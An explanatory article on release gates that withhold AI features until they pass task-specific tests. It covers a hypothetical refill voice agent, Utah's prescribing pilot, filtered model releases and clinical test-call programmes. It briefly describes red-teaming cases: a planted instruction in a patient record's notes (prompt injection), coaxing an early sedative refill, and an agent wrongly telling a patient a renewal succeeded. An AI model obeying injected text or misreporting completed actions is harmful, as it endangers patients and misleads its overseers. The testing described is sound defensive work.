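# Release gates for domain-specific AI features: how capabilities are withheld until they pass task-specific tests

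## What a release gate is

A release gate is a rule that withholds part of an AI system from some group of users until someone produces specified evidence about it and someone accepts that evidence. Software teams have long applied such rules to new versions of ordinary programs, and some AI developers now apply them to particular tasks, such as phoning patients, reading medical records or acting in a web browser. For example, a company might let a hospital use its language model to summarise letters but not to phone anyone, because nobody has yet shown that the model does so safely.

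A capability is something a system can do, whether or not its developer offers it to users. A feature is a capability that the developer offers as part of a product, with its tools, data connections, limits and interface. The intended use is the task, the users and the conditions for which the developer tests and offers the feature. For example, a language model may have the capability to hold a plausible conversation about blood-pressure tablets. This becomes a feature when the developer offers it with a phone line, a pharmacy record and a button that sends a prescription. The phone line and the button add much of the usefulness and much of the risk.

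### Why a general-purpose model is hard to gate

Gating used to be simpler because the same work produced both the capability and the test. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers build a task-specific system. They collect examples of the task with the right answers, train the system on most of them, and score it on the rest. Evaluators know what to measure and what kind of input the system will receive, and others can repeat the measurement. Until the developer has done this work, there is also no capability to withhold, since a program can't read X-rays before someone has trained it to.

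Developers train a general-purpose model on a broad task, typically predicting missing or following words across a huge body of text, and the model becomes competent at many other tasks as a result. Developers didn't choose those tasks in advance, so they have no held-back answers for them. They rely instead on benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning, whose relation to performance on a specific real task Wang and colleagues call "often quite tenuous". The model therefore gains a capability before anyone tests it, if anyone ever does, and users can try the model on their own prescriptions on the day it ships.

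A model's success when someone tries it on a task is weak evidence of its ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a task may be new to the user but closely resemble the model's training material, in which case success is little evidence of how the model will handle harder cases. Results from other settings don't help much either. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, argues that a finding about a narrow system in one setting gave a buyer some information about the next because the task stayed the same, but that general-purpose AI offers no such stability.

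The solution is to specify the intended use before testing. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which draws on eight expert case studies, reports that specialists in genome editing and nanoscience found it hard to set risk thresholds in the abstract but could assess the risks once they knew the application and its context. For a general-purpose model, the intended use gives the test a target, as the training task did for older systems. Because the test is tied to a use, a gate on such a model usually withholds a feature and leaves the underlying capability in place. The developer can withhold the phone line fairly easily, but removing the model's ability to talk about tablets is harder.

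### The parts of a gate

A full gate has six parts, in this order: scope, task training, test, pass mark, decision, and monitoring with the power to withdraw.

The scope is a written statement of the system's intended use and what falls outside it. Every later step depends on the scope, since a test on English-speaking adults is no evidence about children. Task training is whatever the developer then does to fit the system to the job, including further training on examples, written instructions and fixed rules.

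The test runs the system on cases that resemble the intended use, and usually includes red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make it fail or cause harm. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains why this is harder than testing ordinary software. Many different answers may be acceptable, the same input can succeed on one run and fail on the next, and a wrong step early on may only show its effect dozens of steps later. The field also has no accepted standard for when a set of tests is sufficient, so each team uses its own judgement. Grading can also be unreliable, because many teams have a second language model mark the answers. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, found that the reliability of such a grader ranged from 0.040 to 0.618 depending on the model and the subject, on a scale where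 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

The pass mark is the result the test must reach before release is allowed. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, gives a worked case from a marketing assistant that one company used internally. Each new build had to:

- complete at least 80% of its tasks,
- keep the thread of a research conversation in at least 90% of cases,
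- answer within 15 seconds in 95% of cases,
- pass at least 95% of safety tests,
- cite sources in at least 80% of the answers that needed them.

The gate promoted builds that met all five marks, rejected those that fell below 70% of any mark, and sent the rest to engineers for review. Over 38 runs it rejected two builds, both for failing to cite sources, and without that measure it would have promoted both. This is one author's account of his own gate on one system. The rules may also suit only that setting. A build that passed only 67% of its safety tests would go to an engineer rather than be rejected, which may be acceptable for marketing copy but would be alarming for medicines.

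Someone then has to decide whether to release the feature and record the decision. *MERCI Cards* (2026) proposes a form for high-stakes uses, on which the team enters the task, how it selected the test cases, the overall threshold, a minimum score for each dimension of quality, the decision and its reasons, and the human oversight that users still need. If the team abandons the release, it also records why it could not reach the required scores. *AGO AI Quality Gate* adds that "not measured" must be a separate outcome from "measured as bad". Without this rule, a form with a missing result can look much like one that reports no problems.

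After the feature opens, somebody has to watch it in use and hold the power to close it again.

### Good enough, or too dangerous

Developers use gates to decide whether a system is good enough at the task and whether it is too dangerous to offer. Treating these as one question causes confusion.

A release gate can withhold a feature because it scores too low on a quality test, or because the model scores too high on a test of dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers. A low score on a danger test looks like a pass, but the evaluator must also rule out that the test was too weak to bring out what the model can do. Quality depends mostly on how often the feature works well for ordinary users, while danger depends on what the most determined user can get out of the system. A single product can need both kinds of test, and passing one doesn't show that it would pass the other.

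Release gates overlap with three other practices. In a staged release, a developer opens a system to increasingly large groups, or releases increasingly capable versions, and observes the system between steps. Regulatory approval is a public authority's permission to market or use a product for a stated purpose, based on evidence the authority has reviewed. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards each dangerous capability level requires before development or release continues.

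### An example: a voice agent for refill calls

Suppose a company wants to sell clinics a voice agent that takes prescription-refill calls. The agent establishes who is calling, finds the medicine in the record, asks about side effects and any new drugs the patient is taking, and either sends the renewal to the pharmacy or hands the call to a nurse. The written scope covers adult patients of the clinic who call in English about medicines on a fixed list. It excludes controlled drugs, new prescriptions and any change of dose.

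Testers would start with identity, checking whether the agent refuses to discuss a woman's record with her husband even if he knows her date of birth. They would test whether it hears drug names correctly, because on a bad line hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, sounds much like hydroxyzine, which treats anxiety and allergies. They would have callers mention chest pain in passing, to measure under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the case requires. Red-teamers would try to talk the agent into an early refill of a sedative, or plant an instruction in the notes field of a patient's record, which is called prompt injection. Testers would also cut the connection to the pharmacy during a call to see whether the agent still tells the patient that the renewal went through.

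A result below the pass mark on any of these would keep the feature closed, and a good average should not make up for missed chest pain. Missing evidence would also keep it closed. If the test contained no callers with slurred speech, the agent stays closed to them however well it does with everyone else. The feature can also stay closed for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a clinic having no nurse on duty at night to take the calls that the agent hands over.

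Utah has a real programme similar to this one, but with a web application instead of a phone line. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic, a health-technology company, renew existing prescriptions. It limits the system to 192 listed drugs and rules out controlled substances, new prescriptions and changes of treatment. Hydralazine and hydroxyzine are both on the list, but here the patient photographs the label, and the system checks the details against a national prescription database. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal afterwards, and from then on they review a sample of 5–10% each month.

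The contract names the measures, including how often the system approves a request and how often the physician agrees, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) refuses the state medical board's request to suspend the pilot. The letter says that "consistent safety must be demonstrated" before the second phase begins, but does not define consistent safety.

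That makes the first results hard to interpret. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases over five months, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious. By these figures, physicians agreed with the system on about 85% of requests. Nobody can say whether 91% is a pass. It may understate how well the system did, since Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in 97% of cases either the first physician or a second one found the renewal appropriate, so doctors sometimes disagreed with each other. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small; the state has begun an independent review. The Utah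 Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page records that red-teaming by outside testers found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, though the office judged harm to typical users unlikely.

None of this is regulatory approval. State and federal laws do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah officials waived those requirements while the Food and Drug Administration signalled it did not plan to intervene. The state gave permission to gather evidence on real patients, relying on a physician while that evidence was still missing.

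### Where the idea comes from

Drug developers have worked in gated phases for decades. They give a new compound to a small group to look for harm, then to patients to see whether it works and at what dose, then test it against a comparison treatment in a much larger group. A bad result at any phase can end the programme. Manufacturers use a similar process called stage-gate product development, which the management researcher Robert Cooper popularised from the 1980s. Between stages, managers decide whether to continue, hold, rework or kill the project. Microsoft notes that strict testing before release, as in pharmaceuticals and aviation, gives strong assurance but is expensive and slow to adapt. It adds that the experts saw a possible trade-off in pharmaceuticals between this testing and monitoring after a drug reaches the market. That trade-off matters more for AI because a model, unlike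 a drug, may change after approval.

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives a current statement of the idea for AI. It followed a conference in May 2026 and drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, government safety institutes and universities. The fourth of ten principles in a companion report on AI agents (systems that take actions through tools) is "validated deployment". Under this principle, evaluation and release criteria should match the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of the field it works in and the scope of what it can do, and deployment becomes a governed stage with "clear criteria for release, update, and retraction".

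Under the same principle, agent developers build the test environments and grading methods. The organisation that deploys the agent sets the criteria for its own setting and decides how much autonomy to grant and when to widen or narrow it. Third-party evaluators check the agent under realistic conditions. For the refill line, the vendor would build the simulated calls, the clinic would decide which medicines to allow, and an outside tester would call and try to get a sedative. Bengio and colleagues connect this to existing rules, including the explicit go/no-go approval in the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST and the European Union's requirements for registration, consent and withdrawal plans when developers test high-risk systems. They reject one-time approval because an agent that carries memories from one session to the next may stop behaving as it did when it passed.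 Under a separate principle, runtime assurance, deployers are expected to watch for such changes.

The principle doesn't specify a test or a figure, and the companion report acknowledges that there are fewer established technical practices for testing and deployment than for other stages of an agent's life. Many of the report's examples are companies' descriptions of their own methods. They are decent evidence that developers have adopted the idea, but they don't compare harm from agents that went through a gate with harm from agents that did not.

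## How a capability is held back until it passes

A developer can withhold a capability in five ways: leave it out of the model, train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, admit only verified users, or block access to the tools and data that would make it useful. These methods differ in how much of the capability people can still use before it is released, and in how easily the developer can release it later.

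### Leaving it out of the model

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning about a subject by removing text about it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on knowledge related to biological weapons, using harmless questions about published biology as a proxy. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The strict filter removed all flagged documents, about 8.4% of the main training set and 9.4% of a smaller set for the final phase. A milder filter used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the final phase and kept nearly half of them, which suggests that the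 blocklist alone removes a lot of harmless text. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute.

The researchers first had to fix the test, because picking the longest answer every time scored 46% on four-option questions, where guessing should score 25%. They kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone, and added a format that never showed the options together. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on general knowledge and common sense held up. The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing subject through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on it, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training.

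These models were weak by current standards and had no training as chatbots, and the researchers tested their biological knowledge only with factual questions. The filtered models also answered well when given the relevant passage, so a search tool could restore much of the knowledge that the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider running the model on its own servers could connect a database of the missing knowledge only for trusted users.

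*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives some idea of the effect of keeping health out of a model. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data from which they had removed individual medical words and phrases, leaving the rest of each document. An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the compute to predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model did. When they removed whole documents instead, it needed about one-thirtieth. The largest filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US licensing exam. On common consumer health questions, another language model graded their answers for correctness, and they scored about a tenth as high as an unfiltered model. Their scores in biology and other subjects did not noticeably fall.

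That would be a serious drawback for a general chatbot, which could not explain a lab result and might not recognise that someone who mentions crushing chest pain while asking about a diet needs an ambulance.

Filters also make mistakes in both directions. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares two ways of filtering biology out of Wikipedia. A weak filter that removes only the biology articles leaves biology scattered through other articles, while a strict one that also removes medicine, chemistry and earth science discards a lot of unobjectionable material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates filtering as effective against some capabilities, but lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality among the difficulties of filtering very large datasets.

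The main drawback of using knowledge removal during training as a release gate is that the gate is hard to open, because a developer who decides that the model may now handle medicine has to teach it medicine. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during training as well as filtering it out. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much further training on medical papers as it did after filtering alone. They intended this as protection against outsiders, but a developer who wanted to restore the knowledge in the same model would face the same work.

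A developer could train a separate model for each group of users, but Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, consider this too expensive for the largest models. They propose putting knowledge of each sensitive subject in a small module that the developer can switch on for one customer and off for another. During training, text on a subject always updates that subject's module and only sometimes updates the rest of the model. They built an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With a module off, the model did about as poorly on its subject as a model that had never seen the text. One training run did the work of five, at a fifth of the cost. This design suits a release gate because the developer can release a capability by switching on its module. However, the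 largest model they trained had 5 billion parameters, and they mainly measured how well models predicted text, not how well they performed tasks.

A developer can also put the capability in a separate specialised model and decide separately whether to release it. Biologists already use models trained only on proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that leaving viral proteins out of the training data made such models worse at viruses and left their other performance largely intact, but that the effect did not last once outsiders could retrain an openly released model. Keeping a specialised model closed also achieves little if a general model picks up the same skill. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that its most capable ones beat dedicated protein models at a prediction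 task from gene-therapy research, although it had not explicitly trained them for it.

### Training the model to refuse

In refusal training, the developer trains the model to decline certain requests, so the user gets a refusal or a partial answer. The model still has all the knowledge it needs to answer in full.

This method suits a developer who wants to withhold a behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as writing toxic text. A rule like "never change a dose" describes a behaviour, and a refill agent needs to understand doses to do its job, so the developer couldn't enforce the rule by removing pharmacology from the training data.

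A nurse who asks for the maximum safe dose of a sedative may get the same refusal as someone planning to misuse it. Developers try to reduce these mistaken refusals without letting more harmful requests through, and the balance can shift with each new version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, reports that the model refused few harmless requests on sensitive subjects but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The written safety instructions that Anthropic adds to every conversation in its own app improved the handling of harmful requests.

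The developer can lift a trained refusal by retraining the model or, less reliably, by changing the model's instructions. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse questions about hazardous subjects by default and to answer them when a special marker precedes its reply. The provider's software writes the marker in a place that users can't reach, and a user who pastes it into a question still gets a refusal. A provider could allow the subject for one account and not another without changing the model. The knowledge stays in the model, so the method depends on the provider keeping control of the marker, and the paper recommends it only as one layer among several.

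### Filtering requests and answers

A filter is a separate program that reads a model's inputs and outputs and intervenes when it detects a forbidden subject. Developers can adjust the filter without changing the model, so they can sell the same model with different filters to different customers.

Anthropic held back capabilities in this way in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 for general use and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with the same weights. Fable 5 has extra filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers. When a filter triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user can see the switch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level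 model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

When a chemistry question triggers the filters, the user still gets an answer, but from Anthropic's next most capable model. The filters therefore withhold only the stronger model's additional capability. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 on tasks that don't trigger the filters and about as well as Opus 4.8 on tasks that do.

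Anthropic set the filters broadly so that it could release the model sooner, and acknowledged that they would catch harmless requests. It said they would affect less than 5% of sessions on average, but the effect varied greatly by field. At launch, Fable 5 handed over most requests related to biology and chemistry, so a biochemist who paid for it would mostly be talking to Opus 4.8, while a copywriter might never notice the filters. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found it annoying that Fable 5 would not discuss its own system card, but defended the filters. thezvi argued that without them, Anthropic would not have given the public Mythos 5, and everyone would have been using Opus all the time. This is a good argument for releasing Fable 5 with filters, but it doesn't show that they had to be this broad.

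Users also lose some privacy, because Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of all traffic on both models, including traffic from business customers, to look for attacks and for harmless requests that the filters caught. Determined users can sometimes get past both refusals and filters.

A developer opens this kind of gate by narrowing the filter one subject at a time. Claude Fable 5.1, which followed in September, lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, but its biology safeguards did not change. Its cyber filter screens all traffic with a fast check of the model's internal activity, and a second model examines whatever the check flags. Anthropic says the filter catches fewer harmless requests by mistake than Fable 5's filter did at launch, although it still triggers more readily than the one on Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

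### Restricting access to verified users

When filters are separate from the model, a developer can remove them for people it trusts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 without the cyber filters to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. It planned a second programme for selected biology researchers, who would get the model without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cyber filters. Permission in one field need not include permission in the other, since a vaccine researcher, for example, has no obvious need for a tool that breaks into computers.

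This gate relies on evidence about the user. Anthropic checks who applicants are and what they need, but approving them does not show whether the model does the work well. People outside the programme keep the filtered version, if there is one. This disadvantages users who have a legitimate need but are hard to verify, such as independent security researchers or small foreign laboratories. Access widens as the developer admits more people, or when it decides that verification is no longer necessary.

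Developers may also withhold a model from the general public entirely for a while. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request. According to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, OpenAI objected that making such a process permanent would keep the tools from developers, businesses, cybersecurity professionals and international partners who could benefit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but disliked the government choosing the customers. Within a month OpenAI was offering the strongest of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to paying ChatGPT users.

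A list of approved users can matter more than filters. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models, and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Two weeks later the government let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, because Anthropic could name its users. Anthropic was still waiting for permission to restore Fable 5.

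### Withholding tools, data and permissions

The last method leaves the model unchanged and limits what it can connect to. The refill agent, for example, can't send a prescription if the clinic never links it to the pharmacy. A developer might also block some websites for a browser agent, or let an agent draft an email but not send it. Users can still ask the model for information and advice and do the remaining work themselves. Opening the gate is technically easy, since the developer only has to enable a connection or grant a permission.

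Withholding a capability from a product is less effective if people can get it another way. Claude Security, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review, runs on Mythos 5.1. Every Claude Enterprise customer can use Claude Security, but direct access to Mythos 5.1 requires vetting. Anthropic thus offers part of a restricted model's ability for one defined purpose. A customer who wants to attack a network can't do so through the product, and can't use Mythos 5.1 directly without being vetted.

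OpenAI first released Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space where ChatGPT could draw on connected medical records and Apple Health data, to a limited group of users. It opened a revised version to US adults later in 2026. The gate covered only that space and its data connections, so anyone could still get health advice from ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions, and states, "You can ask health questions in ChatGPT without connecting anything."

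Even people with early access to the dedicated health space had more than 70% of their health-related conversations outside it. OpenAI explains that health comes up during other tasks, such as when someone planning meals mentions an allergy. The figure is OpenAI's own count, and OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement how it classified conversations or how many people were in the early group. These people had also chosen to join an early health product, so the figure may not hold for users in general. But even if it is somewhat off, only a small part of the health conversations on ChatGPT took place in the gated space.

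The gate controlled the flow of records. While the connection was closed, ChatGPT could not pull in years of test results and misread a trend in them, or pass a diagnosis to another connected service. A developer has good reason to test for these risks separately. The gate had much less effect on the risk of bad advice. Someone with chest pain who asked whether to wait until morning got an answer from the general model, whether or not they had access to the health space. Users could also upload a lab report themselves. Without the connection, sharing records was slower and the model had less complete information, which might prevent some mistakes and cause others.

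A test of the gated feature can show whether ChatGPT handles connected records well, but most health conversations depend on the general model, which OpenAI updates for everyone. OpenAI evaluates its general models on health questions, using cases and marking criteria written by physicians, but the announcement gives no score that a model had to reach before the public could ask it about their health.

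OpenAI responded to the 70% figure by removing the need to visit the separate space. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can now use connected records in any conversation, including one about restaurants. It asks each time by default, but users can choose "always allow". Before health information goes to another connected service, further checks assess whether sharing it matches the user's request. ChatGPT may also ask for confirmation before some sensitive actions.

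## Training and testing for one task

Before a developer can open any of these gates, it needs evidence of how well the system does the task. One way to get that evidence is to have people use the whole system as its eventual users would and judge what it does. Another is to write a fixed set of cases with a marking scheme and score the model's answers. Hippocratic AI, a US company whose voice agents phone patients, relied mostly on test calls. OpenAI built HealthBench, a set of written cases that it uses to measure how well its models answer health questions.

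### What the calling agent may do

Hippocratic AI (2024) released its first product in March 2024 on the condition that the agents would not speak with patients unsupervised until a third phase of safety testing was complete. Hospitals and insurers could "hire" the agents for jobs the company described as low-risk and non-diagnostic, such as follow-up calls after a hospital stay, check-ins with kidney patients and preparation for procedures. For example, an agent could ask whether a patient was taking her tablets or explain how to get ready for a colonoscopy.

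This limit makes the agent much easier to test, because the company can list what a good call contains and a tester can check each item. One script covers patients with congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid builds up in the body. The caller has to confirm the patient's identity, go through each medicine and dose, and ask about chest pain, breathlessness and swelling. The caller also asks whether the patient has gained more than 2 pounds in a day or 5 in a week, or needs more pillows to sleep.

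The agent still needs clinical judgement within this limit. If a patient mentions new chest pain, the agent has to decide whether to carry on or fetch a nurse. Carrying on when the patient needs urgent care is under-triage, regardless of how the company describes the agent's role.

### Teaching a model to make the call

In *Polaris*, Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues (2024) at Hippocratic AI describe the system of the same name behind the agents. They first trained a model on care plans, medical manuals, drug databases and healthcare regulations. This gave it medical knowledge but didn't teach it how to talk like a nurse on the phone, and they had no existing collection of suitable calls to train it on.

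They therefore created one by having registered nurses hold calls with actors who played fictional patients, each with a medical history, a medicine list and lab results. The actors were instructed to be difficult, so they mispronounced drug names, claimed to take the wrong dose, or gave a blood-sugar reading when the nurse asked for their blood pressure. The nurses then marked the points in the transcript where a specialist check should step in.

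Once the models could hold a call, they played the nurse, while real nurses reviewed their replies and rewrote the poor ones. In the last stage, nurses ranked several possible replies to the same remark, and wrote their own if none was acceptable. They were instructed to consider medical safety and accuracy first, then empathy and how well the reply taught the patient. The developers then trained the model towards the replies the nurses preferred.

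Much of this training was meant to connect everyday remarks with their clinical meaning. A heart patient who says her shoes no longer fit may have swollen ankles, which can mean she is retaining fluid and getting worse.

### Models that check the speaking model

One model generates every reply. Several supporting models process the same conversation and add facts or instructions to that model's input text.

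The identity check is the strictest of these arrangements. At the start of a call, the speaking model has no access to the patient's record. It collects the caller's name and date of birth and passes them to a separate component, which compares them with a protected database. The software loads the record only after a match. Until then, a caller can't get the model to reveal a diagnosis, because the model doesn't have it.

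Other supporting models compare what the patient reports with the prescription, the drug label or the normal range for a lab test. In one test, a patient reported taking 100 mg of doxylamine, an over-the-counter antihistamine with a recommended daily maximum of 75 mg. The system offered to connect the patient with a nurse. GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, told the patient to consult a doctor and moved on to blood sugar.

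Three more models handle the decision to bring in a human. The first checks for worrying symptoms after every remark, and has to distinguish actual neck pain from a figure of speech such as "my job is a pain in the neck". The second tracks whether the speaking model has asked the necessary follow-up questions, and the third decides whether to transfer the call. In a sample call, two supporting models gave the speaking model different instructions about high blood pressure, and the speaking model put the instruction about alerting the care team first.

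The reply needs to be quick, but some of these checks delay it until they finish. Others run in the background and affect only a later turn, so the patient may hear a mistake before the correction arrives. Mukherjee and colleagues also acknowledge that the supporting models can raise false alarms or give conflicting instructions.

### Three phases of test calls

In phase one, fewer than 50 physicians and nurses checked that the agent completed every critical item on the checklist for a given use. Phase two required at least 1,000 nurses and 100 physicians to talk to the agent while acting as patients. Hippocratic AI counted 1,002 nurses and 130 physicians in these two phases, although the *Polaris* paper reports more than 1,100 nurses. Phase three required 5,000 nurses, 500 physicians and the company's partners in the health system.

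Apart from the checklist in phase one, these conditions specify who must test the agent, not how well it must perform. A company could meet the 5,000-nurse requirement with a poor agent. Hippocratic AI said it moved to phase three because the earlier results were promising, but it didn't state in its announcement what result would have stopped the move.

Mukherjee and colleagues report on more than 3,475 test calls. Each tester received a fictional patient's background, played that patient on the phone and filled in a survey. The company also picked 60 of the nurses at random to make similar calls to human nurses, who had the same patient information and goals as the agent. Testers rated the human nurses higher on listening (94.5% against 89.8%) and slightly higher on being as effective as a nurse (87.3% against 85.7%). They rated Polaris much higher on educating the patient, and on getting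 to know the patient as a person (78.4% against 57.6%).

The safety results look even better for Polaris, which testers judged to have given only correct advice in 96.8% of calls, against 81.2% for the human nurses. The second figure seems oddly low, but the testers considered most of the nurses' errors harmless, so they may have counted quite small slips. Polaris did worse on severe harm, at 0.06% of calls (about two) against none for the nurses, but there were too few calls with nurses to show how often they make mistakes that serious.

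The testers also knew when they were talking to an AI system. This could have biased them in either direction, since some people judge a machine more leniently than a colleague and others judge it more harshly. The company excluded testers whose first calls lasted fewer than twenty turns, or about four minutes. This removed people who made no effort, but it may also have removed some who gave up on a bad call.

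Mukherjee and colleagues tested individual skills separately. Polaris recognised 82% of excessive doses of over-the-counter drugs, compared with 58% for nurses and 38% for GPT-4. GPT-4 did slightly better than Polaris at checking a reported dose against a prescription (97% to 94%). GPT-4 had no supporting models, so these results are better evidence for Polaris's whole design than for its speaking model.

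### From 1,000 testers to 6,000

*Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025) reports that the testing had grown to 307,038 calls, evaluated by 6,234 clinicians, across three versions of Polaris and an earlier system. Bhimani is a co-founder of Hippocratic AI and its chief medical officer. Testers flagged possible errors, the company's internal nurses examined the flagged calls, and physicians ruled on those that needed it. The developers used the confirmed errors to improve the system, but an error that no tester noticed would not enter this process.

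| | Only correct advice | Possible minor harm | Possible severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurses, 2024 comparison | 81.16% | 4.12% | 0.00% |
| Before Polaris | about 80% | not given | not given |
| Polaris 1.0 | 96.79% | 1.32% | 0.06% |
| Polaris 2.0 | 98.75% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Polaris 3.0 | 99.38% | 0.07% | 0.00% |

The share of calls with only correct advice rose with every version. Between the first and second versions, minor harm fell by nine-tenths but severe harm rose, although the severe harm rates are based on so few calls that the rise may be chance. The fall to zero in Polaris 3.0, which Bhimani describes as eliminating severe harm concerns, may also be chance.

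These figures don't confirm that the company met its own condition for opening the gate. The 6,234 clinicians included 5,969 nurses, more than phase three required, but only 265 physicians, about half of the 500 it required. According to the same announcement, the framework already allowed more than 95% of patient calls to run "on auto-pilot", which presumably means without a nurse supervising. The company may have counted physicians at its partner hospitals separately, so the shortfall doesn't prove that it opened the gate early.

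A year later, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, described work involving more than 7,000 clinicians, more than 500,000 test calls and over 10 million calls with real patients. Polaris now had more than thirty supporting models. The paper reports that these models reduced the error rate on medications from 3.1% for the speaking model alone to 0.01% for the full system, and the error rate on decisions to fetch a human from 7.4% to 0.07%. If these figures are right, the speaking model would be unsafe to release by itself, and testing it alone would have revealed little about the product.

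The error rate in recognising medical speech was 7.3% with or without the supporting models. The paper argues that many apparent reasoning errors start as recognition errors, such as a misheard drug name or a swapped digit. Asking the patient to clarify can correct some of them.

An error rate of 0.01% in live calls is also a different measurement from a score on hard test cases. Most patients who answer the phone have not taken an overdose, so an agent that missed every overdose could still have a low error rate over all calls. The system's "clinical safety score" in the paper is 99.9%. If that is a share of calls, the remaining 0.1% of 10 million calls would be 10,000.

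Hippocratic AI's own staff wrote all of these accounts. The use of thousands of licensed clinicians as testers gives the results some credibility, but the company chose the cases, wrote the survey and decided which calls to exclude. For an independent assessment, someone outside the company would have to select the sample of live calls, and clinicians the company had not chosen would have to judge them.

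### Written cases and a marking scheme

Test calls are a poor way to compare models because nobody can repeat a phone call exactly. HealthBench tests every model on the same 5,000 conversations, each ending with a user's message, and the model writes the next reply. OpenAI built the benchmark with 262 physicians, who had practised in 60 countries according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. National Law Review's *HealthBench* lists seven themes in the benchmark, including emergency referrals, asking for missing context and global health.

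Physicians wrote a separate set of criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in all. According to TechRound, each is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something that would mislead the user. A second language model, based on GPT-4.1, reads the reply and decides which criteria it meets. The score for a reply is then:

score = (points for all criteria met, including penalties) ÷ (total of the positive points available)

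The benchmark result is the average over all conversations. Suppose a man writes that his chest has felt tight for an hour and he is sweating, and asks which antacid to buy.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +10 | met | not met |
| Explains that this could be a heart attack | +5 | not met | met |
| Asks about his heart history | +3 | not met | met |
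| Uses plain language | +2 | met | met |
| Suggests waiting to see whether an antacid helps | −8 | not met | met |
| **Score** | out of 20 | 12/20 = 0.60 | 2/20 = 0.10 |

Reply B contains more of the desirable points but is much more dangerous. Without the penalty, it would score 0.50, close to Reply A's score. The result therefore depends heavily on the weights the physicians chose and on whether they anticipated the dangerous advice when they wrote the criteria.

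The benchmark score also depends on the automatic grader. The developer checks the grader by having physicians mark the same replies against the same criteria, then comparing their decisions with the grader's. Physicians also disagree with each other, so the grader's rate of agreement with them should be judged against how often two physicians agree. A good result applies only to the grader tested, so evidence about GPT-4.1 doesn't automatically carry over to GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since used to grade a newer version of the benchmark. Graders may also favour long replies, which have more chances to meet a criterion, and the newer version adjusts its scores for length.

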